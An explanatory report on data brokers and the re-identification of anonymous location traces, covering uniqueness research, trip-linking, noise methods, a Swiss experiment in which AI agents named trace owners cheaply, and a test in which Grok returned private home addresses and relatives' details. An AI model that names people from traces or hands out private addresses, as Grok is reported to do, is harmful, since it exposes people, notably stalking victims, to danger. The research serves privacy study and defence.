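Other brokers continue to trade in predictions about people's health. *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026), a KFF Health News article from October, describes what happened to Chris McQueen, who had finished treatment for leukaemia about a year and a half earlier. During routine visits to his oncologist, his phone showed him advertisements for juice cleanses that supposedly cured cancer and for clinics in Mexico that promised recovery with little chemotherapy. McQueen fears that some patients will try such treatments instead of following their doctors' advice.

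The timing suggests that advertisers used McQueen's location, but does not prove it. His searches or the websites he read could have led to the same advertisements, and he cannot see which company put him on which list. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, would not have prevented the use of his location, because it does not cover the location data that a phone sends from a hospital.

Brokers' own files are firmer evidence that health predictions are for sale, but they don't show that the predictions come from location data. For The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), consumers asked a major broker for their records. The files covered their weight, how much they drank and how likely they were to get a mammogram. In *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'*, Geoghegan and Winters (2025) found segments for diabetes and for the likelihood of having anxiety.

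Advertising groups defend the trade in the same KFF article, reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror (2026), arguing that targeted advertising saves people time and pays for websites and apps that would otherwise charge a fee. This benefits most users, but it does not require selling lists of probable cancer patients.

A buyer who has a table linking advertising IDs to names can look up one person even in a segment of millions of IDs. Filters can expose a person without such a table. The FTC said that a Kochava customer could request all the pregnant Muslim women in the company's database. In a small town, a list like that might contain a single phone, and the owner's neighbours would know whose it was.

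An advertisement can also reveal private information about someone to a person who never bought any data. Kochava said it had grouped devices into more than 180 million households, and advertisers can use such groups to reach everyone in a home. If a woman visits a pregnancy clinic, advertisements for baby clothes may appear on a tablet she shares with her partner. An abusive partner could learn of a pregnancy she had hidden from him for her safety. If she was not pregnant, he might still confront her because of the advertisements. The FTC's complaint describes no such case, and a victim would have trouble proving one because she would have to show why the advertisement had appeared.

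## Identifying people in nameless movement records

A health segment can expose someone if its filters leave only one phone on the list, but a location trace can expose a person even in a file of millions, because hardly anyone else goes to the same places at the same times. The New York Times writers showed this for individual phones. Computer scientists have measured how common such unique traces are, how often they lead to a name, and how much blurring the data helps protect people.

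### How few points single out a trace

Uniqueness, or "unicity" in much of the research, is the share of traces in a dataset that can be singled out with a given number of known points, each a place and a time. To measure it, researchers pick a trace at random, draw that many points from it and check whether any other trace contains all of them. They repeat this many times and calculate how often no other trace does.

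An invented dataset of four phones shows how the measure works:

| Phone | 8 am | 1 pm | 7 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | station | office | gym |
| B | station | office | cinema |
| C | station | school | gym |
| D | park | school | gym |

Someone who knows only that phone A was at the station at 8 am has three candidates. Knowing that it was also at the office at 1 pm narrows them to A and B. Knowing the office and gym points instead leaves only A. Each of the four phones has three pairs of points, and six of the 12 pairs single out a phone, so two-point uniqueness is 50%. Uniqueness is 17% with one point and 100% with all three.

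*Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known measurement, which de Montjoye and colleagues published in 2013. The 2013 study used 15 months of call records from 1.5 million customers of a mobile operator. Two random points were enough to single out about half of the customers, and four singled out 95%.

A few points are enough to identify someone because each one rules out most other phones. If one phone in 1,000 was near the right antenna at the right hour, a single point would narrow 1.5 million candidates to about 1,500. A second would leave one or two, and a third would almost certainly leave only the right one. In practice, it takes slightly more points because neighbors often share a commute.

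GPS positions are more precise than call records, so it takes fewer of them to identify someone. In *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015), a single position with its time was unique in nearly every case in two datasets and in 89.5% of cases in a third. However, the datasets covered only between 20 and 536 people each, and a position is more likely to be unique in a small group.

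Blurring the positions gives only limited protection. *There goes Wally* (2018) compared complete traces at different levels of detail. Under the assumptions most favourable to an attacker, a trace had a more than 90% chance of a unique match even when its positions were accurate only to 5 km, however coarse the times were. A 5 km area can hold a whole town, but few people visit the same series of towns in the same order.

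### Whether a larger dataset hides people

Critics argued that these results came from datasets too small to be realistic. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this claim on samples of increasing size from three months of call records covering a million people. Three known points were enough to single out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% among a million. With four points, the share among a million was still 98%.

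They also found the flaw in El Emam's method. The method assumes that every trace is either unique or identical to exactly one other, which always produces the lowest possible estimate. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. From that sample, the method predicts that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the measured figure was 69%.

No one had a dataset of 60 million people to test, so Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model of one. It generates artificial traces based on when people use their phones, how many records they leave, how they divide their time between favourite places, and where the antennas are. In the model, four points were enough to single out 93% of 60 million people.

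The 93% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so the researchers also calculated a minimum that doesn't need the model. Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people must lie below the true value. For 60 million people, that line gives 22% (about 13 million people) with four points and 87% with five.

### From a unique trace to a name

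A unique trace still has no name on it. To find the owner, someone needs outside information about her movements that matches the dataset. In most measurements of uniqueness, researchers assume they have such information, because they draw the "known" points from the same traces they are trying to find. Fiore and colleagues call this the best case for an attacker and unlikely in practice. For example, a photograph posted at 3 pm may show where someone was, but her phone may have recorded nothing between noon and five.

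Wang and colleagues tried to match call records from more than two million people with separately collected locations from the same people's social media and other apps. Other researchers' published methods were right well under 20% of the time, even with dozens of points. Wang's own method, which allowed for gaps and inaccurate positions, was right at most 40% of the time. So 95% uniqueness doesn't mean that a stranger could name 95% of the people in a file.

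This objection is weaker when the stalker already knows his victim, because he has her name and wants to know which trace is hers. A former partner can probably remember far more than four occasions when he was with her, such as a dinner, a flight or a weekend with her parents. If the file covers both those dates and the months since she left, he could follow her trace to her new address. The Pillar found Monsignor Burrill's phone in much the same way.

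A stalker doesn't need a unique match either. If four people match a record equally well, he could visit four addresses. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses a measure called correctness, which is the chance of picking the right person. In this example, each of the four counts as a 25% chance, whereas uniqueness counts all four as failures.

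The most useful clues for a stranger trying to identify the person behind a trace are its anchor points, mainly home and work, which he can find from the trace alone.

Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many US workers share the same combination of home and workplace. The answer depends on how precisely the two places are known:

| Precision of home and workplace | Median number of workers with the same pair |
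|---|---|
| Census block, often a single city block | 1 |
| Census tract, usually a few thousand residents | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

When home and work locations are recorded by block, at least half of workers share their pair of blocks with nobody. When they are recorded by tract, a typical worker is hidden among only 21 people, although thousands live in her home tract and thousands more may work in her work tract. Recording only the counties would protect her much better but make the data useless for most purposes.

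Even an exact home address does not always reveal a person's name. Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried to identify 172 volunteers by name from GPS data recorded in their cars over at least two weeks. Four simple rules estimated where each driver lived, with a typical error of about 60 metres. A program then looked up the estimated positions in a free online telephone directory and correctly named only about 5% of the drivers, or roughly nine people.

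Thees, Müller and Templ, who gave a similar task to AI agents in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), attribute this low rate to the tools of the time. Software that turned coordinates into street addresses often chose the wrong house. The directory also had no entry for 43% of the addresses that the drivers gave as their own, so Krumm could have named at most about 57% of them even if he had located every home perfectly. The 5% rate reflects the limits of the directories and maps of 2007 more than the difficulty of identifying someone from a trace. This matters legally because the test in EU law is whether identification is reasonably likely.

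A flat is still harder to trace to one person than a detached house. If 40 households share a building, the home position leaves dozens of candidates, and picking out the right one depends on the workplace.

### What trained models add

Matching exact points fails when the outside information comes from different days. A trained model can get around this by comparing habits instead.

One of the simplest methods is a Markov model, a table of how often someone goes from each place to each other place. It might show that a phone leaves the office for the gym on 40% of evenings and for home on the other 60%. In an experiment that Fiore and colleagues describe, De Mulder and colleagues built such tables from two months of movements by 100 volunteers. They could then recognise the same people in two later months of movements about 80% of the time, although no single visit appeared in both periods.

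This could weaken the protection people get from resetting an advertising ID or buying a new phone. The new trace starts without a history, but if its owner keeps the same job, gym and Sunday lunch, a model may connect it to the old one. Moving to another town would end most of these habits, so the method is least useful against someone who has given them all up.

A test on 100 volunteers is not enough to judge how dangerous an identification technique would be in a city. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a technique that identifies people correctly 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. Their formula predicts about 21% among 10,000. Other techniques lose accuracy far more slowly, such as the trained model in *Expanding the attack surface*, whose accuracy fell slowly as its location dataset grew. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the data and the model.

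Models can also guess traits that a trace doesn't include. Farzanehfar and colleagues list earlier research that used phone and location data to predict people's income, age, gender, personality and sleeping hours. These guesses can help name a phone's owner. If a directory lists a couple in their sixties and their daughter at one address, a prediction that the owner is about 25 suggests that the phone is the daughter's. The prediction may be wrong, for the same reasons that Kochava's segments could mislabel people.

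#### Joining separate trips

Some publishers try to prevent this by removing the code that links one person's trips. Cycling apps, for example, share journeys with researchers and city planners but leave out the user code, so anyone who recognises one journey should learn nothing about the rider's others.

Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tried to put the trips back together. They used two datasets: 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing. Their program received only the coordinates and times. It worked in three stages:

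1. It joined two trips if one began soon after, and close to where, another had ended, and no other trip fitted.
2. It looked for homes, meaning places that trips left between 6 and 10 am or reached between 6 pm and midnight, and grouped the trips that shared one.
3. It merged groups that had a rarely visited place in common. Two groups that both include the main station probably belong to different people, but two that both include the same quiet side street may belong to one person who often stays with a partner.

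The researchers wrote these rules by hand rather than training a model. They compared them with E2DTC, a deep-learning system that groups similar routes. The rules did better on almost every measure, even though the researchers gave E2DTC the correct number of people, which their own program did not have. A system that compares routes has difficulty distinguishing commuters who take the same road, whereas the rules focus on where people sleep.

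To estimate the danger to individuals, Ströbl and Kapp assumed that an attacker knew four random points from someone's trips. They scored the trips he would recover from 0 to 1, counting both the trips he missed and those that belonged to someone else. The median score was 0.72 in Berlin but only 0.28 in Beijing. Some people were much more exposed than others:

| Most exposed quarter of people | Trips per person | Trips recovered correctly | Other people's trips included |
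|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Beijing | 113 | 75 | 22 |

The number of trips someone had recorded made no clear difference to how easy they were to find. People who often visited places that few others went to, such as a friend's house in a quiet street, tended to be easier to find, although this effect was clear only in Beijing when the attacker had four points.

Many fitness and cycling apps let users hide the start and end of each trip. The researchers simulated this by cutting between 100 and 300 metres from both ends. The median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin but rose slightly in Beijing. Someone who relies on this setting to hide her home cannot tell in advance whether it will work.

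### A hidden city with 100,000 people

In 2024 researchers published YJMob100K, a dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in a Japanese city over 75 days. To protect these people, the researchers withheld the city's name and replaced the dates with day numbers from 0 to 74. They also replaced coordinates with positions on a grid of 200 by 200 squares, each about 500 metres wide.

*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, a paper from the same year, had already suggested that the urban area was Nagoya. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) then recovered the calendar and the position of the grid.

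To find the city, they mapped busy and quiet areas by counting the records in each square, then compared this map with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Because the publishers might have turned or mirrored the grid, they tried all eight possible orientations. For each, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high if the busiest squares are also the most populated. They then combined the squares into 25 large blocks, which reduced the effect of small differences between neighbouring squares. With these blocks, the correlation for Nagoya was close to 1, the highest possible value, and well above that for every other city.

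They next moved the grid in small steps across a map of Nagoya, keeping each move that improved the match. The paper describes the resulting alignment as accurate to the metre, but this refers to the grid's position. A record still places its owner only somewhere in a 500-metre square.

Mishra and colleagues inferred the dates from weekly patterns of movement. A clustering program, which sorts similar items into groups, divided the days into those with sharp morning and evening peaks, as on working days, and those when movement rose and fell gently. Five days in the second group, four Mondays and a Tuesday, looked like public holidays. The researchers searched the Japanese calendar from 2015 to 2024 for the same pattern and found only one match, beginning on 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was 22 October 2019, a one-off holiday for the emperor's enthronement.

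The program also misclassified one ordinary Wednesday as a non-working day, but other evidence supports the date. Activity collapsed on day 27, which would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Six peaks at an exhibition centre coincided with six events there, and the largest peak matched the Nagoya Motor Show.

Recovering the city and the dates doesn't make any trace more unusual. It lets someone use what he knows about a person, such as that she was at the motor show on a certain Saturday. A broker's customer can skip this work, because commercial records normally include real coordinates and times. The rest of the study is more relevant to him, since it measures how exposed people are once both are known:

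| What someone knows | Share of people it singles out |
|---|---|
| One random place and half-hour | about 13% |
| Two random places and half-hours | about 97% |
| Home and work squares | about 68% |
| Home, work and one other frequent place | about 91% |
| Home, work and two other frequent places | over 98% |

A phone's home square was the one where it appeared most often between 10 pm and 6 am, and its work square was the one where it appeared most often between 9 am and 5 pm. About 2,000 people had been in a square that nobody else in the dataset visited, so a single point was enough to find them.

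Mishra and colleagues also marked squares containing places such as hospitals, temples, nightclubs and addiction services. Among people who had been in these squares, more than half could be singled out by the three squares they visited most. A 500-metre square in a Japanese city can contain hundreds of homes as well as a hospital, so a visit to the square is weak evidence of a visit to the hospital. But the squares a person visits can still single them out, whatever they were doing there.

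The researchers deliberately did not try to name anyone. They reported the problem to the dataset's publishers and to data protection authorities, including Japan's.

### Why noise protects a visit better than a home

A phone or a publisher can move each position by a random distance before anyone else sees it. Geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés and colleagues proposed in 2013, does this with a mathematical guarantee. If two places are a distance d apart, any reported position is at most e^(εd) times as likely to come from one as from the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection.

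If ε is ln 4 per 200 metres, the probabilities that a phone at a clinic and one at a café 200 metres away would report the same position differ by a factor of at most four. Someone who had thought the two places equally likely could then be at most 80% sure, after seeing the reported position, that the phone was at the clinic.

The usual method draws the reported position from a distribution called the planar Laplace. If r is the distance from the true position, the density at any point is

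(ε² ÷ 2π) × e^(−εr).

The density is highest at the true position, but there is more room further out. Multiplying by the circumference of a circle, 2πr, gives the density of the distance itself, ε²r × e^(−εr). Its mean is 2/ε, which in this example is

2 × 200 m ÷ ln 4 ≈ 288 m.

For a single visit to a clinic in a city, an error of that size leaves many other buildings as possible destinations. A home is different, because the phone reports it night after night. If each report has fresh noise, the errors point in different directions and largely cancel out when someone averages them. The typical error of one report along each axis, north–south or east–west, is √3/ε, or about 250 metres. After 100 independent reports from the same bed, the error of the average is

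250 m ÷ √100 = 25 m.

That can be enough to pick out a few neighbouring houses. The guarantee weakens much faster, because each new report multiplies the factor by four. It is 4 for one report, 16 for two and over a thousand for five.

A phone could avoid this by reusing one false position for its owner's home every night. Averaging would then give only the false position. But the trace would still have a fixed point, and someone who knew where else the owner had been could still recognise the trace.

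Mishra and colleagues used geo-indistinguishability to add random noise to locations in the Japanese data, at a strength meant to protect positions within a radius of 1 km. The map of busy areas still matched Nagoya best. Estimates of where people lived became only somewhat less accurate as the noise increased.

They also tested randomised response, which replaces some squares with others chosen at random. In a hypothetical city of 100 squares with ε at 2, a phone would report its true square about 7% of the time and each of the others slightly less than 1% of the time. Over 100 nights at home, the home square would appear about seven times and any other square about once. With ε at 6, the phone would report its true square about 80% of the time. This ε has no unit of distance, so its values can't be compared with those above.

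In the Japanese data, values up to 2 made home and work much harder to recover but badly distorted the overall map of where people were. At values of 6 or more, both the map and the guesses about home and work were accurate again.

The third method was deliberately extreme and shuffled the squares separately for each person, so that neighbouring squares no longer lay next to each other. This spoiled most estimates of home and work and made the data nearly useless for planning. Nagoya still came first among the ten cities, although its correlation fell to about 0.4.

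The paper concludes that current methods cannot protect detailed traces without ruining them. Its tests support this for methods that alter one position at a time, but they left out some alternatives. The researchers did not test PrivTrace, which learns general patterns of movement and generates artificial traces from them, because they considered it too slow for a dataset of this size. They did not test other kinds of artificial data either.

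### Publishing counts instead of traces

To plan a bus route, a city needs to know how many people travel between two districts, but it rarely needs to track individuals. It can publish the number of phones in each area at each hour and keep each phone's movement record private. A stalker who sees that 2,140 phones were in a district at noon cannot tell from that count whether a particular woman's phone was among them.

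Noise also works better on counts than on individual traces. Adding or removing ten phones at random barely changes a total of 2,140, but it hides whether a particular person was among them. Hiding a person's position in her own trace takes an error large enough to make that position useless.

Small counts are still dangerous. If only one phone is near a rural shelter each night, a published count of one reveals almost as much as a record of that phone's movements. Publishers can withhold small counts or combine them with counts from neighbouring areas.

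Detailed counts can even reveal whole traces. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) describes a method that reconstructs individual movements from the number of people in each area at each time. The method works because people move predictably. If one area has a single phone at 2 am and again at 3 am, it is probably the same phone. If that area is empty at 8 am and the one next to it has gained a phone, the owner has probably gone there. Repeating this inference across a city produces likely paths, and comparing one day with the next can join them into longer traces.

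Publishing the counts less often protected people less than the researchers expected, because the remaining points came from the most regular parts of their lives. Using larger areas made the reconstructed traces less unique. A weekly total for a whole district is therefore much safer than an hourly count for every street.

Counts are also of little use to an advertiser who wants to reach particular phones, so a broker has a commercial reason to keep selling traces. Someone must still hold the original records to count them. If a thief copies those records, as happened at Gravy Analytics, careful preparation of the published totals does not protect the people who were tracked.

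## An AI agent that names the owner of a location trace

Leaving the name off a location trace protects its owner only as long as nobody works out whose it is. The New York Times writers, The Pillar and the German reporters all identified owners by hand. In June 2026, Thees, Müller and Templ reported an experiment in which AI agents did the whole job without human help, at an average cost of $2.24 a trace.

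### The test on 43 volunteers

Forty-three people in Switzerland agreed to take part. The researchers knew where each of them lived and worked, and simulated phone positions at and around the two addresses. Because they knew whose trace each one was, they could count wrong names as well as right ones. Reporters working with a leaked file can check a name only if the person named is willing to confirm it.

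The agent started with only the coordinates and times. It could search the open web, public records and social media, but only to read them. It did not contact anyone, use a false account or trick people into revealing information. To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish their prompts or code. They also withheld the simulated traces, which are precise enough to lead to the volunteers' real homes.

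Each run had three phases:

1. The first phase looked for the trace's anchor points, in this case a probable home and workplace.
2. The second turned the home position into an address and checked what kind of building stood there. A detached house suggests one household, a block of flats dozens.
3. The third weighed candidate names. A name counted for more if the same person had links to both the home and the workplace.

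A run had to meet several conditions, called gates, to continue. If the evidence was too weak, for example because nothing confirmed the workplace, the run stopped without naming anyone.

Gates matter because a language model can nearly always find somebody who fits part of the evidence. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect of a similar filter on a different task. They asked AI models to identify people from 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person's public details. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right. Keeping only the names that the models marked as high-confidence raised this to between 89% and 97%. But the filter also removed correct answers, and it worked badly with some models. For one model, only 44% of the high-confidence names were right. The Swiss gates had firmer support, since the number of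 flats in a building doesn't depend on a model's confidence.

### Eighteen correct names

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Volunteers whom the agents named correctly | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| The same 18, as a share of those whom anyone could have named | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Correct names among all the names given | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Unidentifiable people whom the agents left unnamed | 14 of 16 (88%) |

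The researchers emphasise the 72%, which covers only the 25 people whom they judged identifiable without ambiguity. Someone who buys a file does not know in advance which owners are identifiable, so the 42% is a better guide to the share he could name. It is also fairer to compare the 42% with the 5% of drivers whom Krumm named in 2007, because his figure covers everyone in his test.

For four more people, the agents found the right household but could not tell which resident carried the phone. Knowing the household usually reveals at least a surname. Two of the four were among the 25, and for the other two, the household was the most anyone could have identified. In all, the agents found the right person or household for 22 of the 43.

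The agents returned no name for five of the 25. In two of those runs, the correct name had turned up, but the run stopped because the evidence was too weak. A user willing to accept more mistakes could relax the evidence requirements and get such names too.

### What a name costs

The 43 runs cost about $96 in fees for using the AI model, including the runs that produced nothing. The cost per correct name was therefore

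43 × $2.24 ÷ 18 ≈ $5.35.

At the same average, a file of 10,000 traces would cost

10,000 × $2.24 = $22,400.

A run took 17 minutes on average and never more than half an hour. Doing 10,000 runs one after another would take about four months. But the runs don't depend on each other, so they can be done at the same time. The researchers ran four at a time and finished all 43 in a day. With 40 at a time, 10,000 runs would take about three days.

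These sums leave out the price of the data and the work of building the system, which still takes some technical skill. They also assume that websites would allow the traffic, but public directories try to block automated visitors. The 43 runs were too few to show how much this blocking would slow a large operation.

Thees and colleagues did not have a person attempt the same traces. The nearest comparison is a study by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, described in *WhereUAt* (Pialat, 2023). CNIL's research lab obtained a free sample of location data from a broker, covering a week of October 2021, and estimated a home and a workplace for each of about 800,000 phones. The lab checked that the data was genuine by finding phones that had followed the route of a Paris road race. It then picked 20 phones at random and searched for their owners by hand. In about a day, it found the names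 of seven people whose home and workplace both matched the estimates.

A person who gets through twenty traces in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each, hardly longer than the agents take, but has to work the whole time. At that pace, 10,000 traces would take one worker 500 days, or about two years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that would cost $160,000, seven times what the agents would cost. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Its agents, which started from a person's name, were 18 times cheaper than professional investigators.

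The two-dollar cost matters little to someone who wants to name the owner of a single trace, because getting the trace is harder. It matters more for whole files. Anyone who ran agents over a broker's file once and saved the answers could then look up some people's movements by name, which such files normally don't allow.

### Who stayed unnamed

Living in a large building gave some protection, because the agent then had to identify the resident through her workplace. If her employer does not list its staff and she does not mention her job online, the agent may be unable to identify her.

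People with little public information about them were also harder to name, while those listed in a public residential register were easier because they could be looked up by address. Leaving such a register would presumably help, but the listing of a husband or parent at the same address can still identify the household.

Neither kind of protection comes from the trace. Two people's records may be equally detailed, but one of them is safe because she rents on the ninth floor. The company that sells the file has done nothing to protect her, and she may lose that protection when she moves. The French lab used official housing and population statistics to rank phones by how easy it would be to name their owners. Working-age people who lived in houses in built-up but not too dense areas were the most exposed.

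Leaving a woman's name off her location trace does little to protect her from a former partner who can recognise it. The trace will show him which building she moved to, however many people live there.

### When the name is wrong

The agent gave only one wrong name, because it mistakenly matched a candidate to a home address. In another run, it inferred the wrong house number from the positions and picked the wrong household. Nobody could have correctly identified the owner of either trace from public sources.

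Human searchers make the same kinds of mistake. Pialat reports that a directory search for an address sometimes returned the person next door. It could also return the owner of a flat instead of the tenant. This is a real danger in France, where a quarter of households own 68% of private housing. A tenant's visits to a clinic or a bar could then be attributed to the landlord.

Someone wrongly named as the owner of a trace may face questions from an employer or spouse, or a stranger at the door, without knowing why. He can't easily disprove the accusation, because he has never seen the trace and his own phone records are not public. The real owner is also at risk, because the trace still shows where she sleeps.

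One wrong name in 19 sounds tolerable, but that share would change with the people in the file. Take an invented city of tower blocks, where only 1,000 of 10,000 phone owners are identifiable. If the Swiss rates held, the agents would correctly name 72% of the 1,000, which is 720 people. They would also put a wrong name to one in 16 of the other 9,000, or about 560. The share of correct names would be

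720 ÷ (720 + 560) ≈ 56%,

and each correct name would cost about $31 instead of $5.35. The one in 16 rests on a single mistake, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher. Still, a buyer who relied on the 95% from the experiment could be badly misled, and so could the people he then went looking for.

### How the limits affect the numbers

With so few volunteers, these rates are imprecise. At 95% confidence, 18 successes in 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%, and 18 correct names out of 19 with an accuracy as low as 75%. The volunteers were also a convenience sample, people the researchers could easily recruit, rather than a cross-section of the population. If they were more visible online than most Swiss residents, the results overstate how well the agents would identify people in general.

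The simulated traces probably made the first phase easier than it would be with a broker's file. The researchers looked at real broker data when designing the simulation but did not match its statistics. Real positions can be noisier, which makes the exact house harder to find. On the other hand, the simulation included only homes and workplaces. A real trace may also show a choir rehearsal or a weekly football match, which an agent could compare with public membership lists and announcements.

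The French hand search is the best evidence on how these effects balance out, because it used real traces. It named 35% of owners, close to the agents' 42%. But both samples are tiny, and Pialat does not report that any of the seven named owners confirmed the result.

Switzerland has an official register that records each building's type and number of dwellings. Many other countries have something similar. In countries without one, an agent would have to judge buildings from rougher evidence and would probably miss or misidentify more people. In the United States, people-search sites might more than make up for the lack of a register. The Swiss agents did not use such sites or face recognition, and the researchers expect that adding such tools would raise the success rate.

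The agent ran only once on each trace. It may search differently each time, so a second run could find someone the first missed or make a new mistake. Repeated runs could therefore raise or lower the published rates.

The effect of the model's age is easier to judge. AI companies have released stronger models since June, which should raise the success rate. Safeguards could lower it, because some models refuse to look for private individuals, and the Swiss results hold only for the safeguards of the versions tested. But a stalker can use a model that no company supervises. Two of the five most accurate set-ups in Wen and Li's test ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A stalker who runs one on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company that might notice the misuse.

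Wen and Li also found that instructions to respect privacy cut correct identifications from 75% to 22% in one comparison. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it.

### Anonymity that rested on effort

Many organisations that release data rely on what statisticians call de facto anonymity. The records could in theory identify a person, but doing so would take more work than anyone is likely to do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves room for this idea. It does not apply to anonymous data, and whether data is anonymous depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

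The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats this as a question of likelihood. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) say the risk of identification must be insignificant, but need not be zero. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that the risk may be insignificant where identification would take disproportionate time, cost or effort.

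Thees and colleagues argue that cheap agents remove the basis for that exception. If an attempt costs $2.24 and needs no human attention, the effort is no longer disproportionate, and a trace whose owner an agent can name is personal data. The regulators seem to expect something similar. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft guidelines mention AI agents as likely to reduce the time and cost of re-identification. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had already concluded in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that the effort needed to identify people no longer protects those who post under pseudonyms.

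A good objection to the argument from cost, at least for raw traces, is that detailed traces were never anonymous. The French lab named a third of its sample without agents, and brokers who called such files anonymous in 2021 were already wrong. The argument matters more for borderline records, such as short or slightly blurred traces, where a human searcher might give up after an hour. The Swiss experiment did not test those, so it can't show how much easier they have become to identify.

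The argument also depends on who holds the data, because under the draft guidelines the same file can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another with better means of identifying people. In a case about a press release, the EU's highest court considered the skills of investigative journalists because they were among the release's expected readers. A small company with no investigators could once say that it had no comparable skills, but that claim is harder to defend if the company can rent an AI agent.

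A legal ban on identifying people can help to make the risk insignificant, but Van Bael & Bellis note that a ban in a seller's contract with its customers does not carry the same weight. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer point out in *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) that a contract also does nothing against a dishonest employee or a leak.

Thees and colleagues want data holders to test their files against AI agents before releasing them, and to use methods with mathematical guarantees instead of assuming that an attacker will lack the patience to identify people. For detailed traces, the noise needed for such guarantees can make the data nearly useless. Under the draft guidelines, it is also good practice to reassess anonymised data from time to time. A broker can do this only with the copy it still holds, not with the copies it sold five years ago, and many of the people in those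 older copies still live at the same address.

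## Chatbots and AI agents that find a home address

The Swiss agents tried to find a person's name from a location trace that already contained the home, but stalkers more often know the name and want the address. In the United States, they have long been able to buy addresses from people-search sites. Chatbots with web search can now read these sites for them, and AI agents can sometimes work out an address that no site lists.

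### Three attacks and the source of each address

Sherman (2026) writes in *Dear Chatbots*, an article for EPIC, that abusers have used people-search sites for decades to find people they went on to stalk, assault or kill. Most of the victims are women. A profile often costs a few dollars or less, and sellers rarely vet buyers seriously. But it can be hard to establish where the address came from in any one attack.

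The best-documented case is the killing of Amy Boyer. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online investigation firm, for several searches on her, which the New Hampshire Supreme Court listed in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Docusearch obtained Boyer's social security number from a credit reporting agency, and a search on that number produced her home address. A subcontractor got her work address by phoning her and lying about the purpose of the call. That October, Youens drove to that address, shot her as she left work and killed himself.

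The court held that an investigator who sells someone's personal information must take reasonable care if the sale creates a foreseeable risk of crime, and that stalking is such a risk. It was answering legal questions from a federal court, so it did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless. The case later settled.

In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. Salas has said that the man had compiled a file on her family and found them through information on the internet. He killed himself, so no criminal trial examined which website, if any, gave him the address. The attack led to Daniel's Law, the New Jersey statute that Atlas's lawsuits are based on.

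The evidence from Minnesota points more directly to people-search sites. In June 2025 a gunman killed state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife, at their homes. According to an FBI affidavit, notebooks belonging to the accused man, Vance Boelter, contained the names of dozens of officials, some home addresses and a list of 11 people-search services. The list suggests that he used these services to look for addresses, but it does not prove which one supplied the addresses he allegedly went to. Press reports said that Hortman's campaign website and Hoffman's legislative page had also listed their addresses.

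### What Grok returned for 33 names

In December 2025 the news site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would give out the addresses of people who were not public figures. The reporters entered 33 names into the free web version with very short requests. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, gave these results:

| What Grok returned | Names |
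|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses or other details of somebody else | about 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34, so either two of them overlap or "a dozen" was a round number.

Grok also provided phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. A stalker could use these even when the home address was out of date. For example, a woman who has left an abusive partner may be staying with her sister, whose address Grok could list. When several people shared a name, Grok often listed them all with their supposed addresses and prompted the user for more details to narrow the search.

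Grok's ten correct answers show that a stranger could get a private person's current address with almost no effort. The test was small, and Futurism did not explain how it chose the names, so the share of Americans Grok could locate may not be close to 30%. The wrong answers could send a stalker to someone who lives at the target's former address or shares the target's name.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. xAI did not respond to Futurism. Its terms of service forbid using Grok to violate a person's privacy, and its published description of the model mentions filters that reject harmful requests. But Harrison Dupré found that the description did not list stalking or requests for personal information among the kinds of harm. When Sherman discussed the results a month later, he mentioned no correction by xAI, though he did not repeat the test.

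### From a broker's page to a chatbot's answer

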